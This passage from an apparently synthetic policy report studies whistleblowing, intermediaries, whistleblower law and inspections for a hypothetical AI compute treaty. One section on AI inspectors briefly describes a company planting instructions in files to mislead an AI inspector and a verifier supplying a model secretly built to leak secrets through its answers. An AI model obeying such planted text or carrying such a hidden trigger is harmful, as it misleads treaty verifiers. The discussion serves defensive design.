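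The intermediary should grade tips and forward all of them except obvious spam. Suppose 100 arrive in a year and ten are true. An intermediary that forwarded only the tips it believed might pass on nine of the true ones and 18 of the false ones. That would spare the verifier 73 investigations but let one violator escape. An official who wanted to bury a report could also always call it implausible. False tips take little work to check at first, because the verifier can begin with records it already holds.

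Destroying the original report protects the secrets and the engineer, but afterwards nobody can check whether the intermediary filtered it honestly. One compromise is to encrypt each original, split the key among several offices, and have them destroy their shares a year after the finding.

With 50 days of training left at data centre 14, the whole procedure can afford to take three days, but not three weeks.

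### Who could do this work

| Candidate | Access to secrets | Independence from the inspected party | Technical skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| National inspector general | Broad, including classified files | Good if a company is cheating, poor if the government is | Mostly legal and investigative; would have to hire AI specialists |
| Security-cleared lawyers | What the client brings, within their clearance | Loyal to the reporter, but the government can withdraw their clearance | Low |
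| Joint panel of both parties | Whatever both parties accept | Balanced as a group, though each member has a side | Depends on the appointees |
| Secretariat of an international agency | Set by the treaty | Fairly good, but member states supply its money and staff | Potentially high, after years of recruitment |
| Evaluators embedded in laboratories | Deep, within limits the company sets | Doubtful while the company chooses them | High |
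| Non-profits | None by right | Good, but they have little protection from a state | Varies; they can consult experts |

A national inspector general is the best intermediary if a company is violating the agreement without its government's knowledge, because the inspector general's officials can already read classified files and the company has no power over them. But if the government itself ordered the training run that violated the agreement, the same office is among the worst choices.

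Non-profits are most useful before a person has decided to report. AIWI, the support organisation that commented on the EU's tool, runs a service that helps insiders put questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information. Psst, another non-profit, offers technology workers an encrypted digital safe for what they know, and its lawyers look for other deposits about the same problem. Matching would suit data centre 14, because two engineers who each hesitated to go first could come forward together. But neither organisation has a right to see classified facts, and companies can put pressure on them. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said that one AI company had sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

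A company's own hotline is a poor substitute for a cleared intermediary. Transformer pointed out that OpenAI's internal channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the complaint.

### When the government is the violator

Most people with clearance to read a state's secrets work for that state. If the state is the violator, they may suppress the report or hand it to the programme it exposes. A foreign intermediary has no reason to suppress the report but may be a spy, and states have grounds to worry about this. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

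A joint panel with a member from each side can prevent either side from burying a report, but only if each member can forward reports alone. If both have to agree, the violator's member can block every report. Even when one member is enough, the violator's member reads the tip on the day it arrives and can warn the site. The panel would work better if a person from a neutral state filtered the reports and the accused party's member checked that work only after inspectors had secured the evidence.

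The engineer could also file the same report with several offices. Suppose three offices in different countries each have a 30% chance of burying a true report and a 5% chance of leaking it to a rival. These numbers are invented, but they show the trade-off:

| Arrangement | Chance that the verifier gets the document | Chance that a rival gets it |
|---|---|---|
| One office | 70% | 5% |
| Full copies to three offices | 97% | 14% |
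| Key split so that any two of the three can open it | 78% | 0.7% |

Full copies suit the short form, because a rival would learn little from it. The split key suits the sealed list of logs, and it does better than a single office on both counts. The calculation assumes that the offices act independently, but three offices in one country would all face the same pressure, so filing with all three adds much less protection.

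Another remedy is to require the intermediary to forward a report by a deadline. In 2019, US law gave the acting Director of National Intelligence seven days to pass a whistleblower's complaint about President Trump to Congress. He missed the deadline, and the committees learned that the complaint existed because the inspector general, who also knew about it, wrote to them himself. They received the complaint about six weeks after it was filed. A delay that long would last for half of the invented training run.

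An agreement could therefore make forwarding automatic. An office in another country would hold an encrypted copy of the short form, and the verifier would receive the key on the fourth day unless the engineer herself withdrew the report. The intermediary could still filter the report badly or grade it low, but could no longer keep it from the verifier by doing nothing.

### How the chemical and nuclear agencies bind their staff

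The secretariat of an international agency would employ people from many countries, perhaps including the inspected party's rivals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, has faced this problem since 1997. The Convention's Confidentiality Annex allows the agency to request only the minimum information it needs and restricts access to staff who need to know. Inspectors may not record information they happen to see that is unrelated to compliance. The agency classifies confidential material as restricted, protected or highly protected.

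Each staff member signs a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the following five years. The agency must notify a state at least 30 days before an employee gets clearance to see that state's confidential information. The Director-General must investigate alleged breaches and can discipline offenders or, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. But the annex exempts the agency itself from liability for what its staff disclose.

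The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has similar rules. Its statute forbids staff to reveal industrial secrets they learn in their work. The Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, requires the agency to protect confidential information strictly, including through conditions of employment and procedures for handling breaches. States can also refuse individual inspectors.

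These rules have not prevented every breach. In May 2019, an internal engineering assessment from the OPCW's inquiry into an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, became public. In February 2020, the agency announced that its investigators had found two former inspectors, both of whom disagreed with the inquiry's conclusions, in breach of their confidentiality obligations. The Director-General said they were not whistleblowers, while their supporters accused the agency of suppressing dissent. An intermediary for an AI agreement should expect similar conflicts, and could reduce the temptation to leak by letting staff attach a dissent to any finding.

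Outsiders also try to break in. In April 2018, the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers after finding them near the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for hacking its wireless network. An office that collected AI secrets would attract similar attempts.

An AI agreement could copy most of these rules, but the secrets are harder to guard. An employee can memorize an algorithm, and a rival could use it within weeks. If the agency had the OPCW's exemption, the developer could not claim compensation from it. The agency should therefore keep most of its staff away from raw reports, however strict their contracts.

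### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. These evaluators could understand a training run and might already know the engineer's colleagues. The terms show how much access developers will currently accept, though the companies did not create these positions to police a treaty.

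Anthropic started first, with a team from METR, the organisation that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company shows this material to evaluators, who share evidence and conclusions. An intermediary would do very similar work, and a report on data centre 14 would also be about computing power.

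According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those on the lowest of three planned tiers will need approval to publish.

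OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may receive source code, training data and saved versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI and may publicly explain the limits on its work.

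OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect security or intellectual property, and it selects the employees Apollo can talk to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If other employees approach Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR story. An engineer who tried to report a covert training run this way would immediately expose herself and warn the violator.

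The terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* also bar Apollo from publishing information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose that. This rule works tolerably in a safety review because a public refusal embarrasses the company. If a company were hiding a training run, however, asking it to attest would tip it off.

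thezvi welcomed the programme but argued that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. OpenAI replied to such criticism, in the story that HeadTopics reposted, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

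A treaty could build on Anthropic's version more easily than on OpenAI's. The treaty would need to provide for private staff interviews, which METR proposed in October, according to Reuters, and a duty to pass suspected violations to the verifier. Someone other than the company would also have to choose the evaluators. Even then, an evaluator who sits with the safety team may never hear of a hidden data centre.

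### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI, which involved no treaty, shows what can happen when the rules for talking to outside evaluators are unclear. AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reported that OpenAI confirmed on 1 October 2026 that it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures. They were the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

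The fullest account is The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI suspected the three of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. In September, its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some had set their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt, who later set up the hotline for AI agents, was then at Redwood Research and had worked for METR on the Hugging Face investigation.

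OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In its statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said its investigation had found a serious breach of trust that went beyond what the three described in their open letter. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

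All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Their individual accounts differ:

- Korbak said OpenAI accused him of contacting a third party through unsanctioned channels. OpenAI had assigned him to work with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job, as Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reported.
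- Balesni said he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets before sharing it.
- Wang said OpenAI told her the reason was repeated access to an executive's email. By her account, she opened one sensitive message by mistake, reported it immediately, and had asked the company to remove her access almost a year before. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that the access itself was not the problem.

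Greenblatt denies being the source of a September article about OpenAI's Astra model in The Information, a technology news site. That article led to the leak inquiry. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which side is right. According to Common Dreams, Congressman Greg Casar said it looked as if the company was firing whistleblowers, but he was responding to the first press report.

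According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the researchers asked OpenAI in their letter to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, and its November announcement included a protocol for conversations between employees and assessors. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. METR has since hired Greenblatt.

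If Balesni's account is accurate, he did the filtering himself, with permission, and lost his job anyway. An agreement should state in writing which office employees may contact, through which channel, and what they may share. Disappearing messages, like those in this case, protect a reporter from surveillance, but they can look like a sign of guilt and leave her unable to prove that what she sent was harmless. An intermediary could prove it for her by keeping the original messages and giving her a receipt.

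### AI systems as intermediaries

Human intermediaries remember what they read. MIRI's 2025 report suggests instead using an AI system that the parties erase after it reads the secrets and outputs a single conclusion. At data centre 14, the parties would load the logs and code onto a trusted cluster, together with an AI model that both had examined. They would ask it whether the chips had trained a model since 1 March. It would answer "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which conveys at most 1.6 bits. The parties would then wipe the cluster or destroy its memory and drives.

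An AI inspector could read far more than a human panel, and nobody could bribe it after the inspection or hire it away. But the company controls the files and could plant text in them telling the AI to treat training as inference. The company will also want to examine the model before trusting it with secrets, and anyone with a copy can practise deceiving it. Choosing the model at random, at the last moment, from several that both sides have examined would make such practice harder.

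The verifier could also cheat. It might supply a model secretly built to answer "undetermined" whenever the code contains a certain method, which would reveal to a rival whether the code uses that method. The parties can limit such leaks by capping the number of questions, though even one answer can be valuable.

Ordinary error is the more immediate problem. In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers had too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They admitted in their report that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones. Greenblatt added that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Models newer than those used in August 2026 may do better, but a false "yes" could start an international crisis.

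Each party could supply its own model. If each model errs 5% of the time and the errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases, and they disagree in 9.5% because exactly one is wrong. People would have to settle those disagreements, and some of those people would then have to see the secrets. Models from different developers may make the same mistakes, so both are probably wrong in more than 0.25% of cases.

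Both sides also have to trust the hardware. China might worry that an American chip keeps a hidden copy of the data, and the United States would have the same worry about a Chinese chip. Neither side could rely on a message on the screen that the memory is empty. Destroying the drives and memory is more convincing, but it doesn't help if the machine has already sent the data out, so the parties would also have to keep the machine off every network.

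For now, an AI system is better suited to a smaller job, such as suggesting cuts to a report that a cleared person has already read. A conclusion drawn from the secret files should at most justify the next step of an investigation.

Erasing the system also erases the reasons for its finding, which an accused government will ask for. The parties could keep hashes of the files, the model and its settings, while the company keeps the files themselves. Either side could then demand a second run and use the hashes to check that nothing had changed.

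## What the law lets a reporter disclose, and to whom

The engineer's report on data centre 14 contains six entries and no model code, but she could still lose her job or go to prison for sending it, depending on who receives it. She has to know both whether the disclosure is lawful and whether her employer may punish her for it, because some laws protect a whistleblower from a lawsuit but not from dismissal.

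The table shows whether each of the four most relevant texts protects a report to a given recipient. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives some whistleblowers immunity for disclosing trade secrets. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill before the US Congress, would protect whistleblowers' jobs. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 provides both kinds of protection, as would Article X of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

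| Recipient | US trade-secret immunity | US bill | EU directive | Article X (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own government | Yes, in confidence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lawyer | Yes | Not listed | Not a reporting channel | Not listed |
| Foreign government | No | No | No, outside the EU | Yes, if it is a party |
| International verifier | No | No | No | Yes |
| Press | No | No | As a last resort | No |

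### Her own government: the United States

If the engineer works in California, Section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the US Code protects her from trade-secret liability when she discloses a secret in confidence to an attorney or, directly or indirectly, to a federal, state or local official. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, quotes the further condition that she do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

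She could therefore tell a federal prosecutor about both the new training method and the chips. She could also go to a state official. New York's Attorney General has opened a confidential portal for people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*.

Breaching a treaty may not meet the condition about a violation of law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a treaty can bind the United States internationally and still be unenforceable in American courts until Congress passes a statute to carry it out. Congress passed such a statute for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998. Without one for AI, a report that a company had exceeded the agreed limit might not concern a violation of law. Her report of the false declaration would probably qualify if the company had filed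 the declaration with a federal agency, because lying to one is already a crime.

The immunity covers only liability under trade-secret law. It doesn't excuse breaking into a computer to get the evidence, and it doesn't cancel a nondisclosure agreement. LawAI notes that courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against whistleblowers, but the threat of a lawsuit can silence people anyway.

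The immunity also doesn't protect her job. To keep it, she would rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which forbids retaliation against employees who report a violation of any law to a government agency or inside their company. But the section doesn't apply to action against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets. If she had described the training method, the company could argue that it fired her for the leak and not for the report, but the six entries give it much less basis for that argument.

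California's SB 53, a law for AI developers that took effect in January 2026, protects reports to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The reporter must reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law's safety rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident of certain kinds could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage.

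SB 53 would not help her. Its whistleblower rules cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and she runs machines. They also apply only to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the invented run uses only 6.2 × 10²⁵. LawAI described a broader earlier version of the bill that covered employees and contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics had sought.

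### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover her. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced it in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be one of these:

- a violation of federal law in the development or use of AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security;
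- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology.

They could report to regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, members of Congress, or people in their company with authority over them or over the problem. An employee who wins a case would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and damages. No contract could waive these rights. But the bill protects only a "lawful act", so it would not cover a disclosure that broke the rules on classified information.

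Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the limited list of recipients is sensible, because a broader law might let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors. They add that the bill would probably not protect reports about highly speculative dangers. A clear numerical limit on computing would help, because the engineer could report that her company had exceeded it instead of having to show that the model was dangerous.

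Supporters of the bill have found gaps in it that would matter under a treaty. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that the bill omits evaluators who examine a developer's models under a partnership, because they are neither employees nor contractors of the developer. The bill would not stop an employer from using a foreign worker's visa against her. They also warn that a company could cite any response to a danger, even a cosmetic one, as proof that it had responded appropriately.

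Lost equity is another gap. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Double pay might not make up for such a loss, and Gitau and colleagues say the case law on unvested equity is unsettled.

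The remedy is also slow. An employee must first complain to the Department of Labor, which notifies the employer, and she can go to court only if the department hasn't decided within 180 days. That wait is twice as long as the invented training run. The remedy may come soon enough to compensate her, but the prospect of it could not reassure her much in April.

In late September 2026, Senator Chuck Grassley, the bill's main sponsor, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), and there is no public sign that it has passed since. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, lists 22 groups behind a letter of support to the committee responsible. If the bill doesn't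 pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The next Congress will have Democratic majorities in both houses and a Republican president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts some opportunities for bipartisan cooperation but describes the scope and timing of any AI law as uncertain.

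### Whether Congress would displace the state rules

Congress could also take protections away. In December 2025, the National Whistleblower Center (2025) and other groups urged it to reject any measure that would override state AI laws, because overriding them would strip whistleblowers of existing protections.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would establish federal whistleblower protections but also override state laws on model development for three years, as Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reported. States could keep laws of "general applicability", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

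On that wording, section 1102.5 should survive because it covers employers of every kind. SB 53's protections are less certain to survive because they apply only to developers of the largest models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the plan would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

The drafters have since split the draft into separate bills, and Trahan is reworking the one on frontier safety, the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico story reporting that the new version would override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) explains that Anthropic's competing draft would also protect whistleblowers, while overriding some state laws, namely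 those on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. None of these proposals is known to have become law, so the state rules still apply.

### Her own government: the European Union

An engineer in the EU has better protection. Since 2 August 2026, the Whistleblower Directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act to national authorities or to EU bodies such as the AI Office, which runs the reporting tool described earlier. The directive protects contractors, suppliers' staff and former employees as well as a company's own workers, so the power engineer who connected the unmarked warehouse would qualify.

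Under the directive, a reporter may lawfully disclose a trade secret if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that she needs to disclose it to reveal the breach. She has no immunity for obtaining the secret through a separate crime, such as hacking. The authority that receives the secret may use it only as needed to follow up on the report.

The necessity test nearly requires a minimal-disclosure report. The chip count and dates at data centre 14 would pass it. Her colleague's explanation of the new training method probably would not, because she can reveal the violation without it. The American immunity has no such test. It depends on her purpose and the recipient, so it gives her less reason to leave the method out.

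The directive covers breaches of EU law, and a covert training run may not be one. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and requires its developer to notify the Commission within two weeks. The invented run passes that threshold after about 14 and a half days, in mid-March, so the notice would be overdue by 10 April. But the Act exempts military systems and largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. A company that did not release the model could argue that it had no duty to notify.

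The EU whistleblower directive would protect people who report a breach of a treaty limit only if that limit were also written into EU law. Even then, the directive leaves the protection of classified information to national law and other EU rules.

### A lawyer

A lawyer can tell the engineer which of these laws apply before she reports anything, and the American immunity covers what she tells an attorney in confidence in order to report a violation. The immunity protects her less reliably if she also hands over documents. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents from its offices and given them to his lawyer. He claimed the immunity, but a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because he had not yet shown what the documents contained or that he would use them only to report a violation. The court also ordered him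 to give up the documents.

If her employer sues her, a reporter may have to prove that she qualifies for the immunity. Disclosing a list of where the company keeps its logs would be easier to defend than disclosing copies of the logs.

The lawyer can pass the report to a federal official, since the statute allows indirect disclosure, but nothing in it lets her pass the secrets to foreign inspectors.

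### A foreign government

If the engineer's own government ordered the training run, she may want to tell another party to the agreement. American law makes this dangerous.

| US law | What it forbids | Maximum penalty | Would it cover the six entries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) | Passing on a trade secret without authority, knowing that this will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls | 15 years and $5 million | Possibly, since the scale and timing of a run can be valuable because they are secret |
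| Espionage Act (18 U.S.C. 793 and 794) | Giving national defence information to someone not entitled to it, or to a foreign government | 10 years; life, or in some cases death, for delivery to a foreign government | Only if the run or the site belongs to a defence programme |
| Export Control Reform Act | Exporting controlled technology without a licence | 20 years and $1 million | Probably not, but training code might count |

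The export rules can apply even if nothing leaves the country. Scher and colleagues describe the "deemed export", in which a company that shares controlled technology with a foreign person counts as having exported it. An inspector from a rival state who read training code in a California office could be such a person.

Chinese law is at least as strict. Under Article 111 of the Criminal Law, anyone who unlawfully supplies state secrets or intelligence to an organisation or individual abroad normally faces five to ten years in prison, or life in especially serious cases. An international agency is an organisation abroad, so the article would apply to a Chinese engineer whether she wrote to the US government or to the verifier.

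### An international verifier

The American trade-secret immunity does not cover disclosures to an international verifier, because the verifier's inspectors are not federal, state or local officials. The engineer could report to an American official who then told the verifier, but that would be useless if the government had violated the agreement.

A report to the verifier could count as economic espionage, depending on how the agency works. The statute covers bodies that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or dominates, and an agency with many members probably isn't one. But Article X of the draft requires its technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. An American who sent it a trade secret would know that China would receive it, and a prosecutor could use that knowledge against her.

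Article X would override such laws if the parties enacted it in their domestic law. It protects employees, contractors, officials, suppliers, researchers and anyone else who in good faith gives the coalition or a party credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation. It also protects their families and close associates. Parties may not dismiss, prosecute or imprison them, cancel their visas or restrict their movement. Nondisclosure agreements cannot be enforced against a protected report.

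Mistreating a whistleblower would itself violate the agreement. The agreement's governing council could add monitoring, demand that the state give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. Scher and colleagues added these provisions because they found nothing comparable in the nuclear field, where neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the inspection rules protect an informant from her own government.

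The draft has two faults that matter for secrecy. First, it sets no limit on what a protected report may contain, so an employee who sent a folder of training code along with a true allegation could claim the same protection as the engineer with her six entries. Second, it allows disclosure of a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, but also requires that nothing be withheld from the United States and China, and it doesn't specify which rule prevails. If either country is the violator, it could demand the report about itself, perhaps including the whistleblower's name.

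### Why a state would license its citizens to inform on it

Under Article X, a Chinese official could report a violation to Washington, and an American official could report one to Beijing, and neither government could prosecute them. Most states regard that as close to treason. A government might also fear that people would use the clause as cover for ordinary spying, and that staff in other secret programmes would expect similar rights.

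Advocates reply that a state's consent changes what the act means. In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. In 1972 the two countries agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty not to interfere with each other's satellites that were checking compliance, so photographing the other side's missile sites became part of the agreement. Scher and colleagues borrow that treaty's language for their clause on satellites. In the early 1990s, the physicist Joseph Rotblat proposed extending the idea to people. Under his proposal, a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons would require every state to give its citizens the right and duty to report violations to an international authority.

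The comparison with satellites is imperfect, because a government expects loyalty from its citizens and can arrest them, which isn't true of a rival's satellites. But in return for its consent, each state gets reports from inside the other's programmes, and a state that means to comply gives up little.

A government could more easily consent to a narrow licence than to Article X, which protects disclosures of any credible information to any party. The licence would let the government's citizens give one named office a fixed list of facts, such as the six entries, and nothing else. These limits would also make it harder to disguise espionage as a report.

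Even so, a state that consents when it signs may start cheating years later. It could then call the same report treason, and courts under its control would probably agree. The clause would help most in countries with independent courts. Elsewhere, a government that punished a known whistleblower would still be in open breach, but that may not help the person in prison.

### Asylum and money

A reporter who can't rely on her own country's courts may need to leave. Article X requires parties to offer asylum or humanitarian protection to whistleblowers and their families, provide travel documents and arrange secure transit. Scher and colleagues cite as American precedents a 1949 law that let the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in weapons or other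 high technology.

The 1951 Refugee Convention is a possible framework for protecting whistleblowers who flee abroad, but it may need an amendment. The Convention requires a well-founded fear of persecution, and a state would describe its case against a whistleblower as the ordinary prosecution of someone who broke a secrecy law. The Convention also protects only people who are already outside their country. Getting out is the hardest step for the staff of a hidden site, and a foreign government's promise of protection can't make their own state let them leave.

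Paying whistleblowers is more contentious. Scher and colleagues suggest that states could offer financial incentives, but they warn in their notes on Article X that this "may be seen as paying citizens to defect on their own countries". Neither their draft nor the US bill contains a clause on payment. Legal 500 mentions the False Claims Act as another route. It lets a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what the government recovers, but only if the fraud cost the government money.

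Rewards have a good record in finance. According to Bullock and Arnold, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012, or about $5 million each. But in Beri and Baker's sample, fear of retaliation deterred more people than money motivated. Compensation for lost pay and equity would address that fear. Paying it from a fund to which all parties contributed would make it harder for the accused state to claim that a rival had bribed one of its citizens.

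### The press and the case of Vil Mirzayanov

Neither American text protects someone who goes to a newspaper. The EU directive does, but only if the authorities have not acted within three months (six in complicated cases), the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or reporting to an authority seems hopeless because the authority may be colluding with the violator or evidence may disappear. Gitau and colleagues recommend a similar rule for the United States. Article X protects only people who inform the coalition or a party.

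The chemist Vil Mirzayanov went to the press because there was no verifier to tell. He had spent 26 years at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet chemical weapons, and had come to run its department for countering foreign technical spying. In September 1992, he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, published an article called "A Poisoned Policy" in the weekly *Moscow News*. It disclosed that the institute had developed a nerve agent more potent than earlier ones, and a weapon based on it, while Moscow was presenting itself as a supporter of a worldwide ban on chemical weapons.

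The article named the institute and officials behind the work but left out the agents' chemical formulas and the methods for making them. Security officers arrested Mirzayanov the next month, and prosecutors charged him with revealing state secrets. His closed trial began in January 1994. He argued in part that the list of secrets he had supposedly revealed was itself secret, although Russia's new constitution forbade the use of unpublished laws against citizens. The prosecutors dropped the case that March, after protests at home and abroad.

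Mirzayanov later moved to the United States. In 2008 he published formulas for several of the agents, now known as Novichoks, in his memoir *State Secrets*.

Vil Mirzayanov's 1992 article on Russia's chemical weapons programme was close to a minimal-disclosure report. He withheld the dangerous details for 16 years, but this did not protect him, because the state treated the programme's very existence as secret. A treaty clause could not have helped him, since the Chemical Weapons Convention did not open for signature until January 1993.

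Publishing the formulas let anyone read them, but it also let chemists learn to detect the agents. In 2016 Iranian researchers reported making tiny amounts of the agents to record their chemical signatures for the OPCW. The Convention's members added Novichoks to its lists of controlled chemicals in 2019, a year after a Novichok attack in Salisbury, England. If a verifier with a sealed channel had existed in 1992, Mirzayanov could have given it the formulas without making them public.

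### Clauses for a treaty

| Clause | Gap it would close |
|---|---|
| Each party makes breaches of the agreement illegal under its own law before the agreement takes effect | American and European protections depend on a breach of domestic or EU law |
| Anyone may give the verifier's reporting office a fixed list of facts, and each party exempts such reports from its laws on trade secrets, espionage, state secrets and export control | The US immunity stops at American officials and lawyers; Chinese law punishes disclosure to any organisation abroad |
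| No party may classify the existence of computing above a set size | A state could otherwise prosecute a reporter for revealing that a site exists |
| Necessary technical detail goes to a cleared intermediary under seal; anyone who deliberately sends weights or code elsewhere loses protection for that part | Article X sets no limit on content |
| The reporting office withholds names from every party, and withholds the tip from the accused party until inspectors have secured the evidence | Article X requires the verifier to share everything with the United States and China |
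| Protection covers suppliers, outside evaluators, visas and equity | The US bill omits or leaves doubtful all but some suppliers |
| Parties issue travel documents on request and pay into a common compensation fund | Refugee law may not apply, and rewards from a rival look like bribes |
| If the office does not respond within 14 days, the reporter may publish the listed facts, but no technical detail | Neither US law nor Article X protects a report to the press |

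The 14 days are a suggestion, chosen because a three-month wait would last longer than the hypothetical training run. Governments would probably resist the exemption from espionage law most, but without it an American or Chinese engineer could commit a serious crime by filling in the verifier's form. Each party would have to pass the exemption before the agreement took effect, because a government that was already cheating would have no reason to pass it.

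## Inspections that test a tip without opening the secrets

By 13 April, the verifier has the engineer's six entries and the intermediary's grade, but no proof. Training at data centre 14 has almost seven weeks left. The verifier has to find out whether the engineer is right while learning as little as possible about the model.

Baker and colleagues suggest escalating steps for ambiguous findings, some of which expose more than others. The last two columns of the table are inferred from their description.

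| Step | What the verifier does | What it learns about secrets | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Asks the company to explain an oddity | Only what the company chooses to say | That the verifier has doubts, and roughly about what |
| Focused investigation | Samples more of the site's chips, records and staff, and runs extra tests | More yes-or-no answers | Which site is under suspicion |
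| More intrusive checks | Lets tests output more detail, then lets more people read the declarations, starting with the company's own staff and ending with inspectors who read code | Kilobytes at first, the code itself at the end | What the verifier suspects |
| Precautionary shutdown | Demands that the company switch off some or all of its chips | Almost nothing | That the verifier thinks the danger is serious |

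Shutting down the chips is the most drastic step but one of the least revealing, because it exposes no code. Leaving 20,000 H100s idle costs $960,000 a day at $2 an hour per chip, the price that Baker and colleagues assume. A company that guards its methods closely might rather bear that cost for a week than let inspectors read its files, so an agreement could let it choose.

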